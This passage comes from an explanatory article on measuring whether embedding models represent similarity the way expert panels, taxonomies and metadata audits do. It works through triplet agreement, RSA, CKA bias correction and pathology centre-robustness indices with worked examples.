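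The paper's main text says the model chose the opposite order because it relied on broad topics, but the appendix lists the same triplet among those the model got right. The example explains the experts' reasoning well but is weak evidence of a model failure.

A safer example is the one-word statement "Psychiatry". An expert judged it closer in meaning to a statement that society needs care and human presence, which digital services cannot provide, than to the one-word statement "Research". The model's embedding placed it closer to "Research". The expert had apparently read "Psychiatry" as a diagnosis of what is wrong with the system, while the model had little information beyond the word itself.

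For triplets with a ratio above 13, the model matched the expert on 24 of 32 for responsible AI, 16 of 19 for welfare and 82 of 136 for the US texts. The US result, about 60%, is low for the judgements that experts expressed most strongly. However, a very high ratio may only mean that an expert stacked two statements, and it isn't obvious why bird counting belongs with leasing documents. Some of the model's errors on the US texts may therefore reflect hasty placement by the experts.

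### Leaderboards, clusters and smaller panels

Analysts often choose an embedding model from a public leaderboard, which averages scores over many standard tasks. The ranking of the 32 models in the exercise correlated at 0.62 with their ranking on the Danish part of one such leaderboard, where the exercise's top model placed only fourteenth. A leaderboard can help make a shortlist, but it is an unreliable guide to which model fits a particular group of experts.

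The researchers also tested whether the exercise predicts how well a model clusters documents. They grouped the statements on each Danish canvas by distance, grouped the same statements by their model vectors, and compared the two groupings. Models that scored well on triplets tended to produce the experts' clusters. The correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the leaderboard.

The triplet judgements and the experts' clusters came from the same canvases, so the 0.86 is not independent evidence. If an expert misplaced a statement, the mistake would affect both scores. A stronger test would use categories that other experts had assigned on another occasion.

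The clustering scores also complicate the main finding, because the students' advantage on triplets did not carry over to clusters. The researchers measured overlap between groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. On the Danish texts, experts scored 0.33 against each other and the best model scored 0.27 against them. On the US texts, the students scored 0.16 against each other, while the best model scored 0.20.

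An analyst may need fewer than six experts to rank models. Rystrøm and colleagues repeated the ranking with every possible subset of two to five experts, and each result correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from all six. The test is somewhat lenient because each subset's canvases are also part of the full data. Even two Danish experts provide 28 canvases. A stable ranking also doesn't mean that a different panel would produce the same one.

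### Differences between groups of authors

The Danish collections recorded the writer's gender for each statement on responsible AI and the writer's political party for each statement on welfare, so the researchers could look for subgroup failures. For the best model on each collection, α differed by 0.028 between men's and women's statements and by 0.068 between the highest- and lowest-scoring of five parties. The corresponding differences in raw agreement were 1.4 and 3.4 percentage points, which fell to 1.1 and 3.1 points after the researchers adjusted for the length of the statements and the words they shared.

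These differences are small and may partly be due to chance. The gap between the best and worst groups' scores can never be negative, so random variation alone produces a gap, which tends to be larger with five groups than with two. The researchers also assigned each triplet to whoever wrote its anchor statement, but the other two statements could come from anyone, which would make a problem specific to one party harder to detect.

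The exercise could still have detected a severe failure. If the model had effectively guessed on one party's statements while scoring 0.39 on the others, the gap would have been about 0.39. The observed gap was much smaller. This result applies only to groups that the researchers had recorded and deliberately included when they sampled the statements.

An unrecorded subgroup would be much harder to find. Only 294 of the 873 responsible-AI statements appeared on a canvas, and about 12% of the possible pairs among those 294 appeared together. If 2% of the statements, or about 17, shared a trait that nobody had recorded, about six of them would appear on a canvas. Those six form 15 pairs, of which about two would appear together, so the panel would have almost no opportunity to show that these statements belong together.

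### Why models can also outscore people

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It compared people with 13 embedding models on the same tasks, using 16 datasets from a public benchmark. The tasks were to classify texts, cluster them, rank documents by relevance and rate the similarity of sentences. People averaged 77.6, and three models scored higher overall, the best of them 80.1.

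Each of these tasks had an answer key, so people could lose points for disagreeing with it. In one task, annotators clustered research papers, and the key came from a preprint server's subject categories. The annotators' groupings matched each other no better than chance. The annotators scored 49.2 against the key, while the best model scored 84.6. Many papers crossed disciplines and could reasonably belong in several groups. A model can do well on such a task by learning how people usually file papers, even if specialists would find another grouping more useful.

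Both results can hold, as the invented hospital example shows. If the answer key lists the drug in each incident report, the embedding will score well and a pharmacist who groups reports by cause will score badly. The pharmacist will outscore the embedding if the standard is the pharmacists' own groupings. *HUME* tests whether people and models can reproduce existing labels, while the Stakeholder Grounding Exercise tests whether a model groups texts as a particular group of experts does.

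The participants and models also differed. The *HUME* annotators had experience in language technology but were not specialists in the subjects of the texts, and El Assadi and colleagues expect that experts would do better on technical tasks. The *HUME* models were larger, with up to seven billion parameters. Language does not seem to explain the difference in results, since the best models beat people on both Danish tasks in *HUME* and experts beat models on the English texts in the exercise. However, people did much better on Arabic sentence similarity, scoring 67.5 against 40.9.

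*HUME* gives little information about subgroups because each task used 20–50 items. A subgroup that makes up 2% of the data would contribute at most one item on average. But it does warn that where human annotators disagree with each other, a model's high score may show only that it has learned the labeling habits of whoever wrote the answer key.

El Assadi and colleagues also tested nine language models from 2025 as annotators. The best averaged 76.1, compared with 81.2 for people on the same tasks. The difference was largest in ranking documents by relevance, where the best language model scored 78.0 and people scored 88.3. People agreed well with each other on that task, so unclear questions probably don't explain the difference.

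### Millions of odd-one-out choices

Far more data exist for images of everyday objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* describes 4.70 million similarity judgements covering up to 1,854 kinds of object. Participants saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. They were members of the public, so the data reflect common judgement about familiar objects rather than expertise.

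*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) treats odd-one-out choices and anchored triplets as two versions of one task, although they provide slightly different information. If someone shown a cat, a dog and a candlestick picks the candlestick, the cat and the dog are closer to each other than either is to the candlestick. The choice does not show which animal is closer to the candlestick, which an anchored triplet could test directly.

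People often disagree about odd-one-out questions, so no model can match every choice. For an early version of the collection, 25 people judged each of 1,000 triplets, and their answers put the best possible score at 67.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The image experiments in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) used 1.46 million odd-one-out choices made by people. A model's classification accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with how often it picked the same odd one out as people. The training data and objective affected this agreement much more than the architecture did. After a linear transformation of their embeddings, the best models agreed with people on 60–61.5% of choices.

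The researchers had enough odd-one-out choices to divide them into 45 sets, according to the concept that separated the odd one out. This revealed weaknesses that were not visible in the overall scores. For example, models trained on captioned images did well in general, but before adjustment they were among the worst on choices about vehicles. A panel of six could not produce enough data to compare 45 concepts.

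Newer models also fall short of the limit. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts images and text. The models matched 37–41% of people's choices when answering immediately and 52–55% when reasoning first. After training on human choices with written explanations, they reached 56–57%, compared with a limit of 68.7% for the full collection. The largest model was not the best after training. These figures come from the models' written answers, so they don't directly measure distances between embeddings.

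Large data sets can also expose problems with the measures themselves. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) compared 27 image models with people using RSA. Most correlations were between 0.4 and 0.5, so the models looked similar. The researchers then removed the object names and tried to match each object in a model's space to its counterpart in the human space using only the distances between objects. The best models trained on images and captions matched about 20% of the 1,854 objects. Models trained on images alone stayed at chance, even though some had correlations of about 0.4, which could come from broad divisions such as animals and vehicles.

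In other data, image models had more trouble with the broad divisions. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people at several levels of detail. Standard models matched 36–57% of the majority choices when the three objects came from very different categories, and 70–94% when two objects shared a category and the third did not. A panel should therefore see both kinds of comparison. Twenty statements drawn at random from a large collection will contain few close neighbours, so analysts may need to select some on purpose, for example by choosing items on which models disagree.

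Features that people cannot interpret may also shape the distances between embeddings. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the similarities in each of 162 image models into 50 features. When few other models shared a feature, human raters usually could not say what its top images had in common. Yet such features contributed about as much to a model's similarities as the widely shared ones. Models with more of the shared features predicted human judgements better.

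### Narrow panels, flat canvases and changing context

Five of the six Danish experts worked at the same think tank, and all six students attended the same university. Colleagues may learn to group texts in the same way, which would raise their agreement and widen the gap between them and the models. The smaller-panel test can't rule this out, because every subset came from the same narrow pool. The local politicians who wrote the welfare statements might also have grouped them differently from the think-tank staff.

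Rystrøm and colleagues deliberately chose narrow panels to capture how one professional community reads the texts. This makes sense if that community will use the results. If the results will also affect other people, the analyst could give the same statements to a second panel. In the invented hospital, six pharmacists might reveal a mismatch that six purchasing managers would miss.

A flat canvas cannot show every pattern of similarity. Three equally different statements fit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but a fourth cannot be placed at that same distance from all three. A square is the closest arrangement for four, but its diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. A threshold of 2 on the ratio of distances would remove that artefact. The distortion grows with more statements. Even in a regular honeycomb pattern, the outermost of 19 equally different statements would be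 four times as far apart as neighbouring ones.

The researchers argue that this distortion makes their estimate of the gap conservative, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose flattening reverses 10% of each expert's triplet judgements at random. Each distorted canvas then multiplies α by 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.8. A comparison between experts involves two canvases, so a true α of 0.80 is measured as 0.80 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. A comparison with a model involves only one, so a true α of 0.50 is measured as 0.40. The measured gap is therefore 0.11, while the true gap is 0.30.

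The argument assumes that the experts' distortions are independent. If colleagues who run out of space on the canvas all ignore the same secondary distinction, their arrangements will agree more than their full opinions do, and the gap will look too large. Still, arrangements seem to capture much of what other methods do. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, the linear transformation learned from odd-one-out choices also improved the models' match with two sets of on-screen arrangements by other participants.

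People judge similarity differently depending on what else they can see. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* gives an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart could go with the dog because both pictures contain animals, or with the canoe because both show vehicles. When a picture of a deer appeared alongside them, people chose the canoe as the odd one out. A method that adjusted similarities to the context picture predicted such choices up to 15% better than one that did not.

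A fixed embedding cannot follow these changes, so some of the gap in the Stakeholder Grounding Exercise may come from context. Rystrøm and colleagues checked this by repeating statements across rounds, three or four times on average. The experts' triplet judgements stayed consistent across rounds, and the distance between two statements generally varied less across one expert's rounds than between two experts in the same round. Context therefore seems to have had limited effect on these texts, although each expert saw only a small share of the possible combinations.

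## Comparisons with category structures written by experts

A canvas records an expert's view of twenty statements, so a large collection needs many canvases. Experts can instead describe the items' categories. A pharmacist who lists the features of double doses, omitted doses and storage faults makes a few dozen yes-or-no decisions, no matter how many reports the hospital has. The analyst then checks whether the categories relate to each other in the embedding as they do in the pharmacist's description.

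This comparison only works if somebody has already sorted the items into categories, because the analyst has to know which vectors belong together. A simple label may be enough, such as a tick box on an incident form or the name of the forum where a message appeared.

### RSA step by step

RSA compares relations between items, so the two descriptions only need to cover the same items. An embedding may have 1,024 coordinates and an expert's table 14 columns, but both give a distance for every pair of categories. The review by Muttenthaler and colleagues links the idea to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who in 1970 compared two sets of relations among the same objects.

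As an example, suppose the invented hospital has four categories of incident. The analyst first averages the embeddings in each category to get its prototype. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding here has only two numbers. Two double-dose reports with the vectors (1.0, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) have the prototype (0.8, 0.6). Let the other prototypes be (1, 0) for omitted doses, (0, 1) for storage faults and (−0.28, 0.96) for cases where a nurse gave the wrong drug.

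The next step is to calculate the cosine distance between each pair of prototypes. All four prototypes have length 1, so the distance between double doses and storage faults is 1 − (0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.40. The four categories form six pairs, whose distances make up the model's dissimilarity matrix.

The pharmacist, who never sees the vectors, fills in a table of features:

| Category | Bedside | Dosing record | Shift handover | Ward stock | Labelling | Equipment |
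|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double dose | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Omitted dose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong drug | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Storage fault | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A common way to turn such a table into distances is the Jaccard distance:

1 − (features both categories have) / (features at least one of them has)

Double doses and omitted doses share three of four features, so their distance is 0.25. Double doses and storage faults share none, so their distance is 1.

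Finally, the analyst ranks the six distances in each matrix and correlates the ranks. Ranks are safer than raw values because Jaccard and cosine distances have different scales.

| Pair | Expert distance (rank) | Model distance (rank) | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double dose, omitted dose | 0.25 (1) | 0.20 (2) | 1 |
| Wrong drug, storage fault | 0.50 (2) | 0.04 (1) | 1 |
| Omitted dose, wrong drug | 0.60 (3) | 1.28 (6) | 9 |
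| Double dose, wrong drug | 0.80 (4) | 0.65 (4) | 0 |
| Omitted dose, storage fault | 0.83 (5) | 1.00 (5) | 0 |
| Double dose, storage fault | 1.00 (6) | 0.40 (3) | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 20. With n = 6 pairs and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 20 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43

Two pairs account for 18 of the 20 points, so the analyst can focus on those. The model places double doses too close to storage faults and omitted doses too far from wrong-drug errors.

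The correlation of 0.43 is no evidence that the model shares any of the pharmacist's structure, because eight of the 24 ways to assign the four category names to the four prototypes give a correlation at least that high. Even a perfect match would occur in one assignment out of 24, or about 4%.

The second matrix can come from a theory instead of a feature table. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) describes "hypothesis-driven" RSA, in which researchers turn any theory into a matrix. For example, the theory that the brain separates living from non-living things becomes a matrix with 0 for pairs of the same kind and 1 for mixed pairs. An analyst can also build a matrix for an unwanted explanation and test it against the experts' matrix.

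### Twenty-eight Reddit communities

Zhu and colleagues applied these steps to Reddit posts from 2018 to 2020 in 28 communities. Seventeen cover mental-health topics, including depression, ADHD and alcoholism, and the other 11 are controls on subjects such as jokes, fitness and legal advice. The embeddings came from two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, before and after training on the community labels.

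The expert table has 14 columns, one for each symptom or behaviour, such as depressed mood, poor sleep or withdrawal from other people. A symptom got a tick if the community's own description mentioned it, if the standard diagnostic manual listed it for the condition, or if a research framework for psychiatry treated it as defining. Two raters independently filled in all 392 cells, one with a background in clinical psychology and the other in computational linguistics. They agreed on 94.1% of cells (kappa = 0.81), and a third person settled the 23 disagreements.

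The control communities have no ticks by design, which could have inflated the agreement between raters. Even if all 23 disagreements were among the 238 cells for mental-health communities, the raters agreed on 90% of those cells. About half of these cells have ticks in the final table, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is again about 0.81.

Consistent raters can still produce an odd structure. In the published table, the anxiety community has five symptoms and the ADHD community has four of those five, so their distance is 0.20. Anxiety and social anxiety share three symptoms out of six, so their distance is 0.50. Autism and ADHD share no symptoms and are as far apart as autism and guns. A clinician might well object to these distances, which would penalize an embedding for placing the two anxiety communities side by side. Coarse yes-or-no profiles are quick to write, but it helps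 to show the experts the resulting distances before using them to score any model.

| Model | All 28 communities | 17 mental-health communities | All 28, controlling for the mental-health split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, pretrained | 0.703 | 0.541 | 0.567 |
| 0.6B, after training | 0.758 | 0.712 | 0.651 |
| 4B, pretrained | 0.735 | 0.628 | 0.609 |
| 4B, after training | 0.789 | 0.763 | 0.682 |

The scores in the first column look best, but they are the hardest to interpret. Zhu and colleagues also built a matrix that records only whether two communities are both about mental health or both about something else. This matrix correlates at 0.71 with the expert matrix, so a model that separated mental-health communities from the rest but captured nothing about symptoms would score 0.71, slightly more than the smaller pretrained model did.

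The empty profiles cause this. The 28 communities form 378 pairs, of which 187 match a mental-health community with a control. A control's empty profile shares no symptom with any other profile, so all 187 have an expert distance of 1. For the 55 pairs of controls, the Jaccard formula gives 0/0, so the analyst must choose a value. The published table yields a correlation with the split of about 0.70 if these pairs count as 1 and about 0.91 if they count as 0, so the researchers presumably used 1. In that case, jokes and fitness are as far apart as jokes and depression. Four pairs of mental-health communities also share no symptom, so 246 pairs, or 65% of the total, have a distance of 1 and contain no information about degrees of symptom overlap.

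Zhu and colleagues rightly treat the 17 mental-health communities as the main test, because the split is the same for every pair there and so cannot raise a model's score. The smaller pretrained model's score of 0.541 suggests that it captures some of the symptom structure.

### Partial correlation and confounds

An analyst who wants to keep all 28 communities can subtract the influence of the split by partial correlation. Let r(M,E) be the correlation between the model's matrix and the experts', r(M,C) the correlation between the model's and the confound's, and r(E,C) the correlation between the experts' and the confound's. Then

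partial r = [r(M,E) − r(M,C) × r(E,C)] / √[(1 − r(M,C)²)(1 − r(E,C)²)]

The numerator subtracts the agreement that the confound alone would produce, and the denominator rescales the remainder. For the smaller pretrained model, r(M,E) is 0.703 and r(E,C) is 0.71. If r(M,C) is 0.50, the result is (0.703 − 0.355)/0.610 = 0.57, which matches the published 0.567.

The same formula works for any confound that an analyst can turn into distances, including which hospital wrote each report. Zhu and colleagues controlled for four confounds. The smaller pretrained model's alignment fell from 0.70 to 0.68 when they controlled for the emotional tone of the words, to 0.64 for writing style, such as sentence length, and to 0.57 for the share of emotional and social words. It fell most, to 0.42, when they controlled for topics, which they extracted with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words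 that tend to occur together.

It is unclear whether topic should count as a confound here. People in the depression and suicide-prevention communities write about similar topics partly because they have similar symptoms, so controlling for topic removes some of the structure that the experts described. The topic model also used the embeddings as input, so its topics are more likely to overlap with them. In the hospital, by contrast, drug names would be an obvious confound for a pharmacist who groups errors by cause, since the same drug can be involved in any kind of error.

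The 0.42 may also be too high. It comes from all 28 communities, and the analysis controlled for only one confound at a time, so the difference between mental-health communities and the others can still contribute to it. A stricter test would control for topic within the 17 mental-health communities.

Another problem with the topic figures is that one of them is lower than the partial correlation formula allows. For a given alignment a and correlation c between model and confound, the minimum is √[(a² − c²)/(1 − c²)]. For the larger pretrained model, a is 0.735 and c is 0.60, so the minimum is 0.53, yet the published value is 0.45. The smaller model's 0.42 is just possible, but only if topics and symptoms correlate at about 0.88. The published values may come from a different version of partial correlation. Topic probably does explain more of the alignment than tone or style, but the exact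 size of the reduction is uncertain.

### Where categories blur

RSA compares prototypes and ignores how widely the items scatter around them. To find the items that drift into another category, Zhu and colleagues define the prototype margin:

margin = (distance to the nearest other prototype) − (distance to the item's own prototype)

A negative margin means the item is closer to another category than to its own. In the hospital example, a double-dose report at (0.28, 0.96) is 0.20 from the double-dose prototype but 0.04 from the storage-fault prototype, so its margin is −0.16. The analyst can count the negative margins for each pair of categories and give the pharmacist the worst cases to read.

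How well two categories separate depends as much on the scatter of their items as on the distance between their prototypes. If the items in each category form a round cloud with standard deviation σ, and the prototypes are a straight-line distance Δ apart, the share of items closer to the other category's prototype is Φ(−Δ/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With prototypes 4σ apart, this share is about 2%. If the scatter doubles and the prototypes stay where they are, it rises to 16%, but the RSA score stays the same.

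Some blurring between categories is expected. If the pharmacist considers double doses and omitted doses closely related, reports on the border between them are less worrying than reports on the border between double doses and storage faults. Zhu and colleagues measure this as the share of borderline items between categories that experts consider neighbours, minus the share between other categories. They report numbers only for a synthetic example with six categories, where simulated training raised the score from 0.237 to 0.521. For the Reddit posts, they describe the topics that communities share, so there is still little evidence that margins work on real text.

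In a small category, each report also pulls the category's prototype towards itself. In a category of five, each report makes up a fifth of the average, so its margin will look better than it should. Leaving each report out of the prototype before measuring its margin avoids this.

### Taxonomies that already exist

In some fields, experts have already written down how the categories relate. Biologists maintain the Cell Ontology, a hierarchy of cell types, and hospitals record diagnoses with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which arranges codes in chapters and sub-groups. An analyst can use these structures as the expert matrix without collecting new judgements.

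*Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Guo and Henao, 2026) measures the distance between two cell types by adding the number of steps from each one up to their lowest common ancestor. In a simplified tree, helper T cells and killer T cells both sit one step below "T cell", so their distance is 2. The lowest common ancestor of a helper T cell and a neuron might be the top of the tree, several steps above each.

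Before using these distances to train a model, they checked whether the ontology matched the data. They averaged the gene activity of each cell type in nine data sets, compressed the averages to fewer dimensions, and compared the distances between them with the distances in the ontology. The rank correlations were positive in all nine data sets, ranging from 0.27 in kidney (33 cell types) to 0.60 in blood (38 cell types). Pooling the cell-type pairs from every data set gave a correlation of 0.40.

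Comparing the gene activity itself with the ontology is a check worth copying. If an embedding of kidney cells scored 0.30 against the ontology, the model would not necessarily be at fault, because the gene activity matches the ontology no better. The expert structure may reflect what cells do or how they develop, and a single measurement of gene activity shows only part of that.

Averages can make the match look stronger than it is. In a separate atlas of human cells, Guo and Henao grouped the pairs by ontology distance and took the mean difference in gene activity at each level. The means rose with each level over the first ten, giving a rank correlation of 1, and then flattened. Individual pairs vary widely around these means, which is why the correlations across pairs in the nine data sets are much lower.

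The model trained to match distances in the ontology also shows that category structure can differ from ordinary cluster quality. It scored 0.7958 on a standard measure that rewards tight clusters by cell type and good mixing of cells from different studies, while an older model, SCimilarity, scored 0.7960. Yet it agreed with the ontology much better than SCimilarity did in most tissues. Removing the part of training that matched distances to the ontology improved the cluster score but sharply lowered the ontology score. However, a model trained to reproduce the ontology ought to do well on a test built from it, so its lead is weak evidence that it represents cells better in other respects.

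Results for medical codes are similar. *SMI* (2026) grouped the embeddings of diagnosis codes into as many clusters as there were major disease categories, then scored the overlap from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, scored 0.39. A model built with knowledge of the hierarchy scored 0.77, though it too had been given information about the categories it was tested on. The gap suggests that BioBERT's embeddings only loosely follow the official categories. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) compared chapters separately and found that adding the hierarchy changed some more than others. An analyst who reports only the overall score would miss a chapter where the embedding does badly.

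Counting steps can mislead because experts divide some branches more finely than others. Guo and Henao list this uneven detail among the limits of the Cell Ontology. In a heavily studied branch with many intermediate levels, cells that are nearly alike can be many steps apart. Resnik similarity, which Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues (2025) explain for medical codes in *KEEP*, depends instead on how specific the common ancestor is. If a share p of all codes descends from that ancestor, the similarity is −log p. With natural logarithms, an ancestor that covers 1% of codes gives a similarity of 4.6 and one that covers half gives 0.7, however many levels lie in between.

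A low score against a taxonomy may also mean that the taxonomy omits a real relationship. Type 2 diabetes often causes chronic kidney disease, but the two belong to different ICD chapters. A model trained on patient records may place them close together, and *xMICD* (2026) gives such relationships as a reason to prefer embeddings to the hierarchy for some purposes. Elhussein and colleagues note that medical hierarchies miss associations that depend on context or appear only in patient data. Because experts build a taxonomy for a particular purpose, the analyst still has to check whether that purpose suits the comparison.

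### Few categories, many pairs

Seventeen categories form 136 pairs, but these pairs are no more independent than triplets from one canvas. Each category appears in 16 pairs, so one unusual community affects about 12% of them.

Zhu and colleagues allow for this overlap when they test for chance by shuffling whole communities and moving each row of the matrix together with its column. Their test can rule out that the model and the experts are unrelated, but not that both merely reflect topic.

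The researchers computed their confidence intervals by resampling posts while keeping the communities fixed. For the smaller pretrained model on the 17 communities, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.66. This range shows how much the score would vary with other posts from the same forums, but not how much it would vary with other mental-health communities. An analyst who wants to generalise to other communities should also resample the communities, or at least leave out one at a time and see how much the score changes.

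Leaving out categories also helps to find a failure in just one of them. If a model matched the experts on 16 of the 17 communities but placed the other at random, about 120 of the 136 pairwise distances would still agree with the experts', and the overall correlation would still be around 0.88. Correlating each community's 16 distances with the experts' would reveal the failure, although a correlation based on 16 distances is a rough estimate.

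Other similarity scores have a more serious problem with small samples. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular alternative to RSA, builds a table of similarities among the items for each representation, centres both tables, and takes the cosine between them. A score of 1 means that the tables have the same pattern. With many coordinates and few items, however, the score is high even for unrelated representations. For two sets of random vectors with d₁ and d₂ coordinates and n items, it is roughly

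√[d₁d₂ / ((d₁ + n)(d₂ + n))]

Two unrelated embeddings with 1,024 coordinates each score 0.98 when compared across 17 categories. Comparing one of them with 14 random numbers per category, the number of symptoms in the Reddit study, gives about 0.67. Even with 1,000 items, two unrelated 1,024-coordinate embeddings score about 0.5. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the same rise towards 1 as features outnumber samples.

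*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this bias affected a prominent claim that models of images and models of text grow more alike as they become more capable. The paper compares 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images with matching texts. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability was 0.86 before correction and 0.45 after it. Part of the bias came from reporting the best match among many layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. The correlation hardly changed, at about 0.85, when similarity was measured by how many nearest neighbours two models share. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, chance overlap is only about 1%.

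The correction by Gröger and colleagues works for any score. The analyst shuffles the pairing of items between the two representations about 200 times, recalculates the score each time, and finds the threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.985, even a CKA of 0.99 falls to 0.33. Gröger and colleagues warn that the shuffling must respect any grouping in the data. If posts are grouped by community, for example, the analyst should shuffle whole communities.

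There is also a "debiased" version of CKA. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise or breaking the link between items raised the standard score but not the debiased one. However, corrected scores can also be too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) proves that a popular estimator can be close to zero for perfectly aligned representations when researchers observe only some of the items and some of the features. The fourteen symptoms are a sample of what experts could have listed, so comparisons with their tables may have the same problem.

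RSA with a rank correlation does not drift upwards in this way, because its average over all possible relabellings is exactly zero, but with few categories its chance scores spread widely around zero, as the four-category example showed.

### How category averages erase a subgroup

Suppose the hospital has 100 double-dose reports. The 95 about adults all have the vector (0.8, 0.6). The five about children have the vector (0, 1), the same as the storage faults, so a search for a child's double dose returns storage faults.

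Averaging all 100 moves the double-dose prototype from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.76, 0.62). Its distance to storage faults falls from 0.40 to 0.37 and to wrong-drug errors from 0.65 to 0.61, while its distance to omitted doses rises from 0.20 to 0.23. The order of the six distances doesn't change, so the RSA score stays at 0.43. In this example, children could make up almost a sixth of the double doses before the score changed.

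The prototype margin does better because it is calculated for each report. All five children's reports have a margin of −0.37, while the adults' reports have margins of about 0.20. The analyst has to look at the individual values, because the average margin for double doses is still 0.17, which doesn't suggest a problem. Five storage faults filed under the wrong cause would produce the same margins, so the pharmacist would have to read the reports to tell the two cases apart.

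If the hospital records age, the analyst can make children's double doses a fifth category. The pharmacist gives this category the same features as adult double doses, so the expert distance between the two is 0. The model's distance is 0.40, so this single pair is enough to show the mismatch.

Without such a record, it helps not to assume that each category forms one compact cloud. *On metrics for subpopulation detection in single-cell and spatial omics data* recommends measures based on each cell's nearest neighbours because they do not depend on the overall shape of a class. In the hospital, the analyst could list the reports whose neighbours mostly have a different recorded cause. The list would include the children's reports but would not show that they have age in common.

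## Audits that use metadata already on file

If most of a report's neighbours have a different recorded cause, the next step is to find out what they do share with it. Many organisations can do this without new expert labels, because they already record where each item came from as well as what it is. The analyst counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours share its meaningful class and how many share only an irrelevant trait, such as the hospital of origin.

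Pathology is the main test case. Laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, stain them and scan them. Stains, procedures and scanners differ between medical centres, so images of the same kind of tumour can differ in colour and sharpness. Pathology foundation models, which learn from large collections of tissue images, turn small patches of these scans into embeddings. A pathologist wants patches of the same kind of tumour to have similar embeddings wherever the tissue came from.

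### Ten pathology models in January 2025

To measure how strongly centres shape the embeddings of ten public models, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, collected 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour data. The patches covered five cancer types and five centres. Twenty of the 25 combinations were available, and each contributed ten patches from each of ten slides. The robustness index is

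R_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here i runs over all patches, j runs over the k nearest neighbours of patch i by cosine distance, y is the cancer type and c is the centre. 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The numerator counts neighbours with the same cancer type, and the denominator counts neighbours from the same centre.

In an invented example with three patches and ten neighbours each, the counts might be:

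| Patch | Same cancer, same centre | Same cancer, other centre | Other cancer, same centre | Other cancer, other centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

In total, 15 + 4 = 19 neighbours have the same cancer type and 15 + 9 = 24 come from the same centre, so the index is 19/24 = 0.79. The centre influences these neighbourhoods more than the cancer type does.

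With k = 50, only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84. The choice of 50 is somewhat arbitrary, and *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25. But de Jong and colleagues also plotted other neighbourhood sizes, and for every model except Virchow2, the centre outweighed the cancer type among the closest 200 neighbours.

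Very different embeddings can score about 1. Random vectors would, because a random neighbour in these data shares the patch's cancer type 21% of the time and its centre 21% of the time. An embedding that put each combination of cancer and centre in its own tight cluster would too, because all 50 neighbours would share both traits. An embedding that grouped patches perfectly by cancer and ignored the centre would score about 4, not the infinity that the paper gives as the ideal, because about a quarter of the neighbours would still come from the same centre by chance. Compared with 4, a score of 1.2 is modest.

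The centre also affected predictions. The researchers classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and examined the mistakes for breast and colon cancer, the two types with data from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours that voted for the wrong cancer would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, the figure was over 95% among the closest neighbours. A breast-cancer patch could therefore be labelled "colon" because the same laboratory had stained it and its colon-cancer neighbours.

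Linear probes had the same problem. They identified the centre with 93–99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69–83%, and they made more mistakes on the patches that the neighbour vote often misclassified because of the centre.

### Newer benchmarks and models

Neighbours that share both cancer and centre raise both totals in the 2025 index, although nobody can tell which trait brought them close. PathoROB, a later public benchmark, leaves them out. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give its version of the index as

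RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class as the patch but from a different centre, and OS is the number with a different class but from the same centre. In the invented example, SO is 4 and OS is 9, so the index is 4/(4 + 9) = 0.31. The benchmark also excludes neighbours from the patch's own slide. Scores run from 0 to 1, so they are not comparable with the 2025 ratios.

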